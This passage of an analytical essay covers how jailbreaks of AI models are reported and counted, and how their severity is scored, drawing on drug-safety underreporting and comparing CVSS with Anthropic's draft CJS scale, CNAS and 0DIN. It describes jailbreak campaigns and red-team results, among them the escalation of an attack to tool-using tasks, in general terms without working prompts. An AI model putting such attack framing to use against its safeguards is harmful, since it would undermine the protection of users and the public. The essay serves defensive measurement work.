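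The tester also cannot tell whether the developer fixed the jailbreak on purpose. A new classifier aimed at this technique would lower the success rate, but so might retraining meant to improve the model's writing, a shorter system prompt, a server fault, or a routing rule that sends more requests to a weaker model. The developer might also have started treating the tester's account differently after 50 suspicious requests on day 10. A second tester with a separate account could check for this.

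Further tests can suggest why a jailbreak stopped working. If lightly reworded versions still work, the developer may have blocked only the original wording. If unrelated jailbreaks and ordinary tasks also get worse results, a broad change is more likely than a targeted fix. Neither result proves whether the change was deliberate, because a deliberate fix can have broad effects and an accidental change can affect only one technique.

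A developer that has fixed a jailbreak on purpose can add it to the tests for every later release. If the success rate fell as a side effect of another change, nobody may be testing for the jailbreak, and the next update could bring it back.

If the developer has kept the system from day 10, it can run the old and new versions side by side, then restore one old component at a time. If restoring only the old classifier brings the success rate back to about 36%, the new classifier caused the drop. To show that it changed the classifier because of the jailbreak, the developer would need a record of that reason from before day 15.

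## Failures that go unreported and failures reported too often

Even if every jailbreak report identified the exact system behind the output, the number of reports would not show how often that system fails. The number depends on three things at once:

expected reports = exposure × failure rate × chance that someone reports a failure

Exposure is how much people used or attacked a system in a given period. Suppose a developer receives 100 reports of a jailbreak in a month. People might have tried it 2,000 times, succeeded half the time and reported one success in ten. Or they might have tried it a million times, succeeded 1% of the time and reported one success in a hundred. The jailbreak is far more reliable in the first case, but there are 9,900 unreported successes in the second, compared with 900 in the first.

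If the count doubles the next month, the exposure, the failure rate or the chance that a failure is reported could have doubled. Dividing the count by the exposure leaves the failure rate multiplied by the chance of a report. The developer has to measure one of those separately to learn the other, or assume a limit on how much reporting varies, as the sequential test for drug reports does.

### Drug reactions that nobody reports

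Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked intensively for drug reactions in hospitals or general practices. Across the studies, a median of 94% of those reactions had never reached a local, regional or national reporting system, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

This spread makes it hard to correct a count for underreporting. If 94% of reactions go unreported, each report stands for about 17 reactions. At 82% it stands for between five and six, and at 98% it stands for 50. Multiplying every count by 17 could easily give an answer three times too high or too low.

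Serious reactions were underreported only somewhat less. In 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median underreporting rate was 85%. Some general-practice studies found less underreporting of serious reactions, but in five hospital studies the median rate for serious reactions was 95%.

Other estimates vary just as much. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. At one Australian centre, staff had reported the reactions of 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. A single centre isn't comparable with a whole country, but the gap suggests that reporting depends heavily on who is paying attention. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* still describes the extent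 of underreporting as unknown.

These percentages don't apply to jailbreaks, but the same method can be used for them. Someone has to search a sample thoroughly for failures, then check how many of those failures were also reported.

### The Eltroxin surge

Publicity can inflate a count by prompting more reports even when failures have not increased. This is called stimulated reporting, and New Zealand had a dramatic case of it in 2008.

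Eltroxin is a brand of thyroxine, a hormone that people with an underactive thyroid take every day. In 2007 its manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, introduced new tablets with the same active ingredient but different inert ones. New Zealand's monitoring centre had received 14 reports about thyroxine since 1973. By the end of August 2008 it had 663 about the new tablets, according to Medsafe's *The Eltroxin formulation change*, an analysis by the centre's director, M. Tatley. Of these, 622 arrived after newspapers and television took up patients' complaints in mid-June, when the rate rose from about 5 reports a month to about 250.

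More patients were also taking the new tablets because pharmacies were running out of the old ones. But many had switched by early 2008, so this can't explain a fiftyfold jump in reports in the summer. Regional differences also suggest that publicity increased reporting. Auckland, where the story got less media attention, had about 31% of the population and 16% of the reports, while three regions with heavy local coverage had 22% of the population and 41% of the reports.

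The regulator, Medsafe, had both the manufacturer and an independent laboratory retest every batch sold in the country. According to Scoop's *Media statement*, the laboratory found that the new tablets were acceptably potent, dissolved as required and contained no unexpected or excessive impurities.

An earlier trial in 36 healthy volunteers had compared how much thyroxine reached the blood from the new tablets and from an older Eltroxin formulation sold in Europe. Regulators normally want the 90% interval for the ratio between two products to lie within 80% to 125%. Medsafe's *Eltroxin Formulation Change* (2013) reports that every measure met this standard except the peak level after subtracting the thyroxine that the body makes itself, which had an interval of 77% to 89%. Medsafe accepted this because thyroxine stays in the body for days, so the total dose absorbed matters more than the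 peak.

The patients may still have been right. Medsafe expected a few people to notice a difference, since small changes in thyroxine levels can have effects. Tatley counted 30 reports in which symptoms went away when the patient stopped the tablets and came back when the patient restarted them. He also found that patients described their symptoms in their own words, without stock phrases from the news, and concluded that "a real issue is apparent".

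The 30 cases are weaker evidence than they look, because the patients knew which tablets they were taking. People who expect a medicine to harm them can develop symptoms for that reason alone (the nocebo effect). By April 2009 reports had fallen almost to their old level, although about 80% of thyroxine patients were taking the new tablets that June. Those who reacted badly may have moved to other brands, which New Zealand had approved by then. The most likely explanation is that a small real problem accounted for only part of a very large surge in reports, and the counts alone couldn't have separated that part from the rest.

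Publicity can also change which failures people report. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, studied New Zealand's switch to a single generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. Side-effect reports averaged 6 a month before any coverage, about 26 during a period of newspaper stories and 79 during four months of television items. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television items mentioned, rose from 0.4 a month to 24, while reports of dizziness, which they didn't mention, rose from 0.2 to 7. Comparing the mix of reports before and after the coverage would therefore have shown a large change in the drug's apparent side effects.

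A news story about a jailbreak leads people to try it, whereas coverage of Eltroxin didn't persuade healthy people to start taking thyroxine. The story would distort the count of reports because the number of attempts and the chance that each is reported can both rise while the model stays the same.

### Alerts and launches

Eltroxin may be an extreme case. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) examined 100 drugs about which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had issued alerts. For 43 of them, the researchers could also set a sham alert date, five quarters before the real one, as a control. Reports rose by at least half after 7 of the 43 real alerts and after 7 of the sham ones.

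This is decent evidence that official alerts don't usually cause a surge in reports to the database, though reports did surge for a few drugs. The comparison could miss a modest effect, because the sham dates fell earlier in each drug's life, when its use was more likely to be growing anyway. An official alert also gets much less attention than an item on the evening news. Four of the five researchers worked for a company that analyses the same database, so they had some interest in showing that its data are reliable.

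Many drug-safety researchers also expect reports to peak about two years after a drug's approval and then fall. They call this the Weber effect, after a 1984 study of anti-inflammatory painkillers in Britain. Doctors there had instructions to watch new drugs closely for two years. Weber attributed the decline to fewer reports of mild reactions, and found that reports of serious ones stayed fairly constant.

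The pattern is much less common in recent American data. *The Weber Effect* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) followed 62 drugs and found that reports typically rose for about three quarters and then levelled off. Only six of the 42 drugs with long enough records showed a clear decline. But the researchers had no sales figures. If use of a drug is still growing, a steady number of reports means fewer reports per patient. *Diverging Safety Signals* found the peak for one of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy.

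An early peak in reports can also reflect a real peak in problems. *Effectiveness of drug safety measures* used surveillance of all patients taking the arthritis drug iguratimod, so it didn't depend on who chose to report. Reactions were most common immediately after launch and fell after the company introduced safety measures.

Jailbreak reports could peak when an AI model launches because more people attack it then, but also because its safeguards may be weakest before the developer has seen any real attacks. It would therefore be a mistake to discount launch reports by a fixed amount to correct for the excitement.

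### Who reports a jailbreak, and who keeps quiet

Some people would report a failure if they knew where to send the report. Hailu and Mohammed (2020), in *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia*, found that about a third of health workers did not know how to report a drug reaction. Jailbreak finders can have the same trouble. Barton-Cooper and Gleave needed personal contacts inside AI companies to get attention for their findings, and most finders have no such contacts.

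Others don't report jailbreaks because they fear losing their account or being sued. Trying to extract harmful output breaks the developers' usage policies, so reporting a jailbreak can mean admitting to a violation. Companies sometimes promise not to punish good-faith security research, but many exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes, so the promise may not apply. Non-disclosure agreements also deter some people from joining private bounties.

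Criminals have the strongest reason not to report a jailbreak, since a report would help the developer block a method they are using. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. In medicine, serious harm is sometimes reported more often than mild harm, but the most harmful uses of jailbreaks may be the least likely to be reported.

Some failures are reported too often because jailbreakers gain followers by being first and lose nothing by posting a weak example. Dai and colleagues found that some users who posted about GPT-4o's flattery in 2025 had set out to provoke absurd or dangerous replies. Their posts were useful, but they showed what a creative person could get out of the model, not what ordinary users were seeing. Funny or alarming failures also get more attention on social media than those that affect few people or take a long conversation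 to appear.

Grievances and lawsuits can increase the number of reports. A researcher whom a company has ignored may publish a flaw to force a fix. In medicine, lawyers file reports on behalf of clients who are suing. *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals* (Brennan, 2019) cites two FDA officials who wrote that such reports can affect the detection of safety signals. If lawsuits over chatbots become common, the number of reports about them could depend as much on the timing of court cases as on the models' behaviour.

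### Paying for reports when AI can write them

Paying people who find failures may encourage them to report, but it can also bring in more reports than anyone can check. In July, Hale (2026) reported in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub now runs a public and a private bounty scheme.

Suppose a bounty pays $500 and a machine-written report has a 1% chance of winning it. Each report is then worth $5 on average to the sender, so anyone who can produce them for less gains by submitting as many as possible. If an engineer needs an hour to check each report, the company spends an average of 100 hours per valid finding.

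A private scheme can limit the number of reports by admitting only people with a good record, but newcomers still have to build that record somewhere, as the security engineer did at DEF CON.

Jailbreak programmes have an advantage over ordinary bug bounties because a company can require the exact prompt and automatically run repeated tests, with and without the jailbreak, before anyone reads the report. This would filter out many empty claims, though it wouldn't settle whether the output was dangerous. It would also be fairer than rejecting every AI-written report, since AI systems find real flaws too.

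Whatever the filter, a company that starts paying for reports shouldn't compare the number of submissions before and after, because the chance that someone reports a failure has changed even if the model hasn't.

### Remedies that don't depend on volunteers

Legal duties can raise the number of reports without revealing more about the product. European rules began requiring drug companies to forward reports of non-serious reactions to the EU's database. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* attributes a jump in German reports between 2017 and 2018 to this change. Most of the increase came from consumers and concerned non-serious reactions. An analyst who didn't know about the law could have concluded that the drugs had started causing more reactions.

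A similar duty on AI developers would be worthwhile because it would stop them from quietly discarding reports. But developers can pass on only what they know, and a duty that begins when they discover a failure gives them a reason not to look for failures.

Anonymous reporting would help people who fear a ban, but it has two drawbacks. The developer can't ask which settings the finder used, and one person can pose as fifty. A private mailbox attached to the case number would solve the first of these drawbacks, since both sides could exchange messages without the finder giving a name.

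Acknowledging a report takes even less effort, but an automated receipt like the one Barton-Cooper got is not enough. The developer should also tell the finder whether it reproduced the jailbreak and what it decided. People who get an answer will plausibly report again, but there is little evidence on such measures, even in medicine. Hazell and Shakir called for research into whether online forms, direct reporting by patients and better training would help.

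Random samples from the developer's logs are the best remedy, because they include people who would never report anything. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) took a similar approach to two eye medicines, comparing voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with reactions per 10,000 doses in a study that actively monitored patients.

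Suppose an AI service's classifiers flag 10,000 conversations in a month without stopping them. Reviewers read a random 500 of these and find 50 successful jailbreaks, which suggests about 1,000 among all the flagged conversations. If users reported 20 of those, the reporting rate was about 2%.

Jailbreaks are harder to count among the unflagged conversations. If reviewers read 5,000 of them and find no jailbreaks, the true rate is probably below 3 in 5,000, or 0.06%. But 0.06% of 9.99 million conversations is about 6,000, so the classifiers could have missed several times as many jailbreaks as they flagged. A much larger sample would narrow the estimate, but it would cost more and intrude further on users' privacy. Log sampling also can't cover open models that people run on their own computers.

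### Estimating what nobody has found

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate a hidden total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. To count fish, biologists catch and mark some, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. If a third are marked, the first catch probably contained about a third of all the fish.

The same reasoning works for jailbreak techniques if two groups find them independently. Suppose public posts contain 40 techniques that work on a model, a private bounty has 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The public posts therefore contain 12/30, or 40%, of the techniques in the bounty. If they also contain 40% of all techniques, the total is 40/0.4 = 100. The general formula is

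estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) / number on both.

The two lists together contain 58 different techniques, so about 42 remain unseen. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and a standard 95% interval for the total runs from about 65 to 129.

Copying makes the method fail because it increases the overlap without any further searching. In the table below, the true total is always 100.

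| | Public posts | Bounty | On both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent discovery | 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 |
| Bounty hunters copy 10 more techniques from posts | 40 | 40 | 22 | 73 |
| Secrecy rules keep 6 shared techniques out of posts | 34 | 30 | 6 | 170 |

Copying makes the search look nearly complete when it isn't. Secrecy makes it look less complete than it is, because people who submit to the bounty may have to stay off public forums. Both problems probably affect real jailbreak lists, and the totals wouldn't show which error was larger.

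Some techniques are also much easier to find than others. Easy ones tend to appear on both lists and hard ones on neither, which makes the estimate too low. A technique that criminals keep to themselves has almost no chance of appearing on either list, so the estimate leaves it out. The estimate also requires the total number of techniques to stay fixed while people search, but that number changes whenever the developer updates the model.

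A developer can avoid the copying problem by counting conversations and using a random sample of logs as one of the lists. Each conversation is then equally likely to be sampled, whether or not the user reported it or learned the trick from someone else. If both lists come from volunteers' reports, capture-recapture can suggest that more techniques probably exist, but it is less useful for estimating how many.

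### A news story on day 8

In the invented example of the developer with 120 jailbreak posts, suppose a news story about the most common technique appears on day 8. Independent reports of that technique rise from 4 in the first week to 18 in the second. An outside tester tries the technique 50 times on day 5 and succeeds 17 times (34%), then tries it another 50 times on day 10 and succeeds 18 times (36%).

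A higher success rate can't account for the whole increase in reports. Reports rose 4.5-fold, so the success rate would have had to rise from 34% to 153%. It may have changed somewhat, since the 95% interval for the ratio between the success rates in the two tests runs from about 0.6 to 1.8. But the best estimate is that exposure multiplied by the chance of a success being reported rose about 4.2-fold. The tester can't tell how much of that rise came from new people trying the jailbreak and how much from people who now thought their success worth reporting. The developer could find out by counting attempts in its logs.

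After the unannounced change on day 15, the success rate falls from 36% to 6%, yet 9 more reports arrive in the third week and 3 in the fourth. If people had kept trying and reporting at the second week's rate, weekly reports should have fallen from 18 to about 3. Some people may be reporting conversations from before day 15, and others may have started trying the technique late, so the extra 6 reports in the third week don't necessarily show that the jailbreak still works well.

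Sorting the reports by the date of the conversation would help. If 6 of the 9 describe conversations from before the change, the other 3 are close to the number expected from the tests. Without the tests, though, the decline would prove very little, because fading interest in the news story could have produced the same 9 reports and then the same 3 even if the developer had changed nothing on day 15.

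## How to score the severity of a jailbreak

A jailbreak that works on 36% of attempts could be an emergency or a nuisance, depending on what it gets the model to produce. Developers need to know which, because they can't block every jailbreak. In June 2026, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article for security professionals.

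Severity means how much harm a flaw could do if the report about it is true. It should be scored separately from how likely the report is to be true, because a badly documented report may describe a serious flaw. Suppose a stranger emails a developer one cropped screenshot of what looks like a universal jailbreak for weapons advice. The developer might give it 10 out of 10 for severity and a 10% chance of being real. Another jailbreak only makes the model swear, but testers have confirmed it a thousand times, so it gets 1 out of 10 for severity and a 100% chance of being real. Multiplying severity by probability gives both a score of 1, but someone should test the weapons jailbreak today, before dealing with the swearing.

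A jailbreak record should have one field for severity and another for the evidence, such as "screenshot only" or "18 successes in 50 attempts". CVSS, the usual severity score for software vulnerabilities, used to combine the two. In version 3.1, an analyst could mark confidence in a report as "unknown", which multiplied the score by 0.92. Version 4.0, released in November 2023, dropped that adjustment.

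### How CVSS 4.0 builds a score

An analyst using CVSS 4.0 first chooses one of a few set answers for each of 11 base metrics. Five metrics describe how hard the attack is, including whether the attacker can work over the internet, needs an account, or needs a user to do something. The other six record the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the vulnerable system and in any systems beyond it.

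Earlier versions of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) used a formula to turn answers about a vulnerability into a score. For version 4.0, the designers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups and had experts judge which groups were worse. They used those judgements to give each group a score between 0 and 10. Software then subtracts a small amount if a vulnerability is less severe than the worst case in its group.

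A vulnerability scores 9.3 if anyone on the internet can exploit it, without an account or a user's help, to gain full control of one system and nothing beyond it. Scores of 9.0 and above are "critical". If nobody has published an exploit or reported an attack, the analyst can add that information, which lowers the score to 8.1. An organisation can adjust the score again for its own circumstances, for example if the affected machine holds nothing confidential.

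A CVSS score is zero if all six impact metrics are "none", whatever the other answers are. This makes CVSS a poor fit for jailbreaks, which can produce dangerous advice without any loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The Zero Day Initiative nevertheless gave a ChatGPT policy bypass a score of 6.5, so one careful analyst could plausibly score a bypass at zero and another score the same bypass at 6.5.

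Analysts also disagree about the severity of ordinary software vulnerabilities. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder and colleagues (2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they rated some metrics inconsistently for very common types of vulnerability, including the top three on a 2022 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. In a follow-up, 59 participants rated the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% changed their severity ratings. Most evaluators knew that CVSS had problems but still considered it useful.

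Two people may disagree because they have different training or imagine the software installed in different ways. When someone disagrees with their own earlier rating, it's more likely that the description or the metric allowed more than one answer. Wunder and colleagues studied CVSS version 3.1, so their results can't show whether it helped that version 4.0 removed "Scope", a metric many analysts found confusing. We should expect at least as much disagreement at first with a new scale for jailbreaks, because its vocabulary is less settled.

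### Which vulnerabilities attackers use

Even with perfectly consistent severity scores, a defender couldn't decide what to repair first from the scores alone. By mid-November 2026, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

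That share is about 1,400 vulnerabilities. Suppose defenders treated 40,000 of the 100,000 as urgent because of their severity scores, and these included 80% of the exploited ones. They would have fixed 1,120 exploited vulnerabilities, but about 97% of their urgent repairs would have gone to vulnerabilities that nobody was known to have attacked.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) tries to narrow the list by estimating the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. It uses more than 1,400 features and data from companies that watch for attacks. Resilient Cyber reports that defenders who follow EPSS can cover the same risk with one-eighth of the repair work needed when following CVSS. CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited is more certain than a forecast, but vulnerabilities are added too late to protect the first victims.

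Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. In CISA's version, an analyst judges whether anyone is exploiting the vulnerability, whether attackers could automate the exploit, how much control it would give them, and how the damage would affect the organisation's work and the public. Each path ends in an instruction, from routine tracking to immediate action. According to Resilient Cyber, CISA directive BOD 26-04 has replaced repair rules based on CVSS with SSVC.

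An EPSS for jailbreaks would be hard to build. EPSS forecasts depend on many organisations seeing attacks, but attempts to jailbreak a commercial model appear mainly in one company's logs. A list of jailbreaks that criminals have used would be easier to start, since some developers already publish accounts of misuse.

### Serious and severe

Drug regulators distinguish between serious and severe events, which security specialists tend to treat as the same. An event is *serious* if it has an outcome such as death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or if doctors judge it medically important. An event is *severe* if it is intense. A severe headache is usually not serious, but even a mild heart attack is. Seriousness determines how quickly a company must report the event.

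The patient must also have been at risk of dying at the time of the reaction. It isn't enough that the reaction could have been fatal if it had been more severe.

In these terms, a jailbreak that makes a model drop every refusal is a severe failure of its safeguards, but it isn't serious if the model then produces only insults. A jailbreak that works once in fifty attempts could be serious if the one answer helps somebody shut down a hospital. Laws on AI incidents are also mostly based on outcomes. CVSS and the jailbreak scales modelled on it use "severity" for the harm a flaw *could* do, so they can rate a flaw before it has hurt anyone.

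A developer could still use the regulators' yes-or-no list for a first sort of the reports. Any report that somebody had used the jailbreak in a real attack, for instance, would go to the front of the queue. Raters would probably agree more often on such a list than on a five-level scale.

### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026, after the Fable 5 shutdown showed that there was no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scale covers only cyberattacks, so it can't rate a jailbreak that produces advice on biological weapons.

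A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What the rater judges | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large saving of experts' time, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets and types of attack the same technique works on | One vulnerability | Many different attacks |
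| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

Capability gain measures how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's hacking ability, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs to use it. A jailbreak could therefore help an expert hacker enormously but take weeks of prompt-writing to reproduce. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If only one in twenty of the model's suggested exploits works, an attacker needs hacking expertise to identify it, so the model's output doesn't replace that expertise.

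If the capability gain is zero, the rater stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise the rater adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. Raters can raise that level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives the example of a narrow, unreliable jailbreak that reveals a new critical vulnerability in widely used software. Raters can also raise the level if no fix is likely soon, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with other unfixed ones.

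*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a standard attack on databases, is CJS-0 because common tutorials already contain it.

The draft also has three hypothetical examples in which someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a widely used Java logging tool. Log4Shell became public in December 2021, with a CVSS score of 10. Two of the examples are set in that month, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the vulnerability then, so the capability gain is large. The third is set today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

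Log4Shell still has a CVSS base score of 10, because an unpatched server is as easy to break into as it was in 2021. Unlike the CJS scale, which rates what the jailbroken model adds, CVSS rates the vulnerability itself.

The scale would at least have shown that the argument over Amazon's report was about capability gain. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models implied a gain of zero, while the officials' account would put it at or near 4. To choose between them, a rater would have had to try the technique on tasks that the weaker models fail.

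### The CNAS and 0DIN scales

CNAS proposes that the US government judge each jailbreak on universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality is similar to Anthropic's breadth, but can extend across unrelated subjects such as hacking and chemical weapons. "Unlocks" means how dangerous the resulting content is, and the rating is lower if that content is already available. Diffusion means how many people could obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, and the rating is worse for a published prompt than for a published description of the technique.

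Depth records whether a jailbreak works for a single question, through a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task with tools. Anthropic's draft has no direct equivalent. The UK AI Security Institute's attack on Fable 5 moved from single questions to tasks with tools within days, and a rater using the CNAS axes would have rated the later version as worse.

Resilient Cyber also argues that the same technique is much more dangerous against a model that controls a company's production systems than against a customer-service chatbot. Neither scale has a separate axis for the product around the model. CVSS lets organisations adjust for it, but the newsletter expects most of them to skip that adjustment with jailbreaks, as they did with CVSS.

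CNAS assigns no points, which avoids false precision but gives officials no way to rank a broad jailbreak with minor results against a narrow one with dangerous results. It suggests responses ranging from a patch, to restricting access to people with verified identities, to withdrawing the model, but leaves officials to decide which combination of ratings justifies which response.

0DIN does use a formula. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score is

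10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD).

BV and BM represent the range of vendors and models affected, RT represents how readily the technique transfers to other subjects, and FD represents fidelity, or how much of the prohibited content the model actually produced. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) lists illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations among the subjects that 0DIN's automated graders cover. Each grader scores the output from 0 to 100, and 0DIN accepts a result for its bounty at 70% or more.

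The weights suit a company whose customers use many vendors' models and want to know how widely a technique works, but they suit a single developer less well. If a jailbreak extracted perfect instructions for a new kind of attack from the world's most capable model, but worked on no other model or subject, it would get all 3 points for fidelity and few of the other 7. The formula also ignores what the attacker could have found elsewhere, so instructions copied from a library book can get full marks for fidelity.

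0DIN's catalogue shows the maximum and average test scores across the affected models. A technique that scores 90 on one model and 10 on nine others has a maximum of 90 and an average of 18. The maximum is more useful to the developer of the badly affected model.

### How publicity and secrecy change the level

On Anthropic's scale, someone who finds a jailbreak can raise its severity by posting it, because publication can raise the discoverability score from zero to the maximum without changing what the jailbreak does.

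This is right as a measure of present danger, because a technique that thousands of people can copy needs a faster fix than one that only its finder knows. But it makes the level a bad basis for bounties, since paying by level would reward leaks. It also makes the level a bad basis for comparing companies. A developer that made every finder sign a non-disclosure agreement could report lower levels than a more open rival, even though the agreements wouldn't stop a criminal from discovering the same techniques.

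Publishing the discoverability score separately would solve most of this, much as CVSS keeps information about attacks apart from the base score. A bounty program could then set payouts without it, while the team that schedules repairs could still use it.

### What a zero is measured against

Because public tools keep improving, the capability gain from a jailbreak will usually shrink with time. A severity level therefore needs a date and a named baseline, such as "CJS-0 on 30 June 2026, compared with Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7". The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) similarly recommends that threat models state the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and which attackers the developer has in mind, from novices to advanced hacking groups.

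A jailbreak's severity score can depend on which attacker the scorer assumes. Anthropic reserves its top score for capability gain for jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or speed up experts. A jailbreak that made ten thousand novices moderately competent would score lower, although those novices together might do more damage than a few experts working faster.

Raters also have to decide whether the baseline includes other companies' jailbroken models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports FAR.AI's estimates of what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts, but jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost less than $300. If help from a jailbroken Grok 4.5 counts as already available, a jailbreak that gets the same help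 from Fable 5 scores zero.

That zero correctly describes the added risk, since an attacker could take the easier route. But it is a poor guide to whether Anthropic should fix the jailbreak, because every developer could give the same reason for leaving the same weakness open, and the attacker would then have a choice of models. Raters could avoid this by recording the attacker's gain over two baselines, one being tools used as their makers intended and the other being everything an attacker can get.

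### Developers that grade themselves

A developer has an interest in finding that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing, and because scoring stops at zero, one favourable judgement ends it. The rule against lowering a level helps if a manager wants to overrule a high total, but it doesn't prevent someone from choosing low scores for the axes.

Publishing the four scores would be a partial answer, because outsiders could challenge a specific one. A general claim that a jailbreak isn't serious is hard to refute, but if the claim is that existing tools can do the same thing, anyone with those tools can test it.

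Resilient Cyber recommends that an independent standards group own the scale, and suggests OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, as the most natural choice. OWASP is already developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which also covers problems such as poisoned training data. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and so has a stake in the recommendation, but the concern about independence is reasonable. Software security offers only limited reassurance, because many software makers score their own vulnerabilities and NIST no longer routinely adds a second score.

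Developers may keep control of the scale for now. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, had proposed its own CVSS-style rating. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. A scale shared by several rivals is harder for one company to skew, although they all have an interest in low scores.

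### Adding up the points

The scores on each axis are ordinal, so they rank jailbreaks without measuring how far apart they are. Adding scores from different axes assumes that a step on one axis adds as much severity as a step on another.

Suppose jailbreak A scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on every other axis. It gives experts a lot of help with one attack, but it takes skill to use and nobody else knows about it. Jailbreak B scores 1 on every axis. Both total 4, so they get the same provisional level.

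Anthropic could defend adding the points, because it describes the scale as "logarithmic in spirit". If each point multiplies the risk by the same factor, adding points is equivalent to multiplying risks. With a factor of 3, A and B both come to 3⁴, or 81. The stop at zero also makes sense on this view, since a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities adds no risk, however many people know it.

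The factors might not be equal, though. If a point of capability gain multiplies the risk by 10 and a point on any other axis multiplies it by 2, A's risk is multiplied by 10⁴ = 10,000 and B's by 10 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 80. A would then be 125 times as risky as B, even though their totals are the same. Finding the true factors would take data on how attackers use jailbreaks, and very little exists.

Developers could avoid the assumption by using CVSS 4.0's method, in which experts compare whole combinations of scores and say which is worse. Four axes with five steps each would give 625 combinations, which is manageable if the experts sort them into groups first. Developers could also replace some steps with measurements. For example, the cost of an attack in dollars, which FAR.AI estimates, would be a better measure of ease than a rater's impression, because $200 is always twice $100.

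### Scoring the most common technique

In the invented example of the developer with 120 jailbreak posts, the most common technique appears in 34 independent reports. It works on 36% of attempts on day 10 and 6% on day 20. None of these figures shows what it unlocks, so the level depends on an assumption:

| | It unlocks only what free scanners can do | It unlocks expert-level exploits for many kinds of software |
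|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 4 |
| Breadth | Not scored | High |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | High on day 10, lower on day 20 |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Maximum |
| Level | CJS-0 | At or near CJS-4 on day 10 |

If the technique unlocks only what free scanners can do, the scoring stops there, and the 120 posts and the news story don't matter. If it unlocks expert-level exploits, it closely resembles the public prompt that Anthropic rates CJS-4.

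On day 10 an attacker has a 59% chance of succeeding within two attempts, which fits the description of an easy-to-use jailbreak. By day 20 that chance is 12%, and the attacker needs 12 attempts for better than even odds. The ease score should fall, but perhaps not by much, because a simple program can make 12 attempts in minutes. The news story on day 8 brought in more attackers but doesn't change the discoverability score, which was already at its maximum because people had posted the technique in the first week.

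To choose between the two columns, the developer would have to test the jailbroken model and the baseline tools on the same difficult tasks. Until then, it should record both levels and the assumption behind each. It should also take easy precautions, such as closer monitoring, as if the higher level were correct.

### What a trial of raters would have to measure

In a trial, raters from AI companies, governments and independent laboratories could score several dozen case files without consulting one another. Many of the cases should have a capability gain close to zero, because a disagreement over such a small gain can move a jailbreak all the way to CJS-0.

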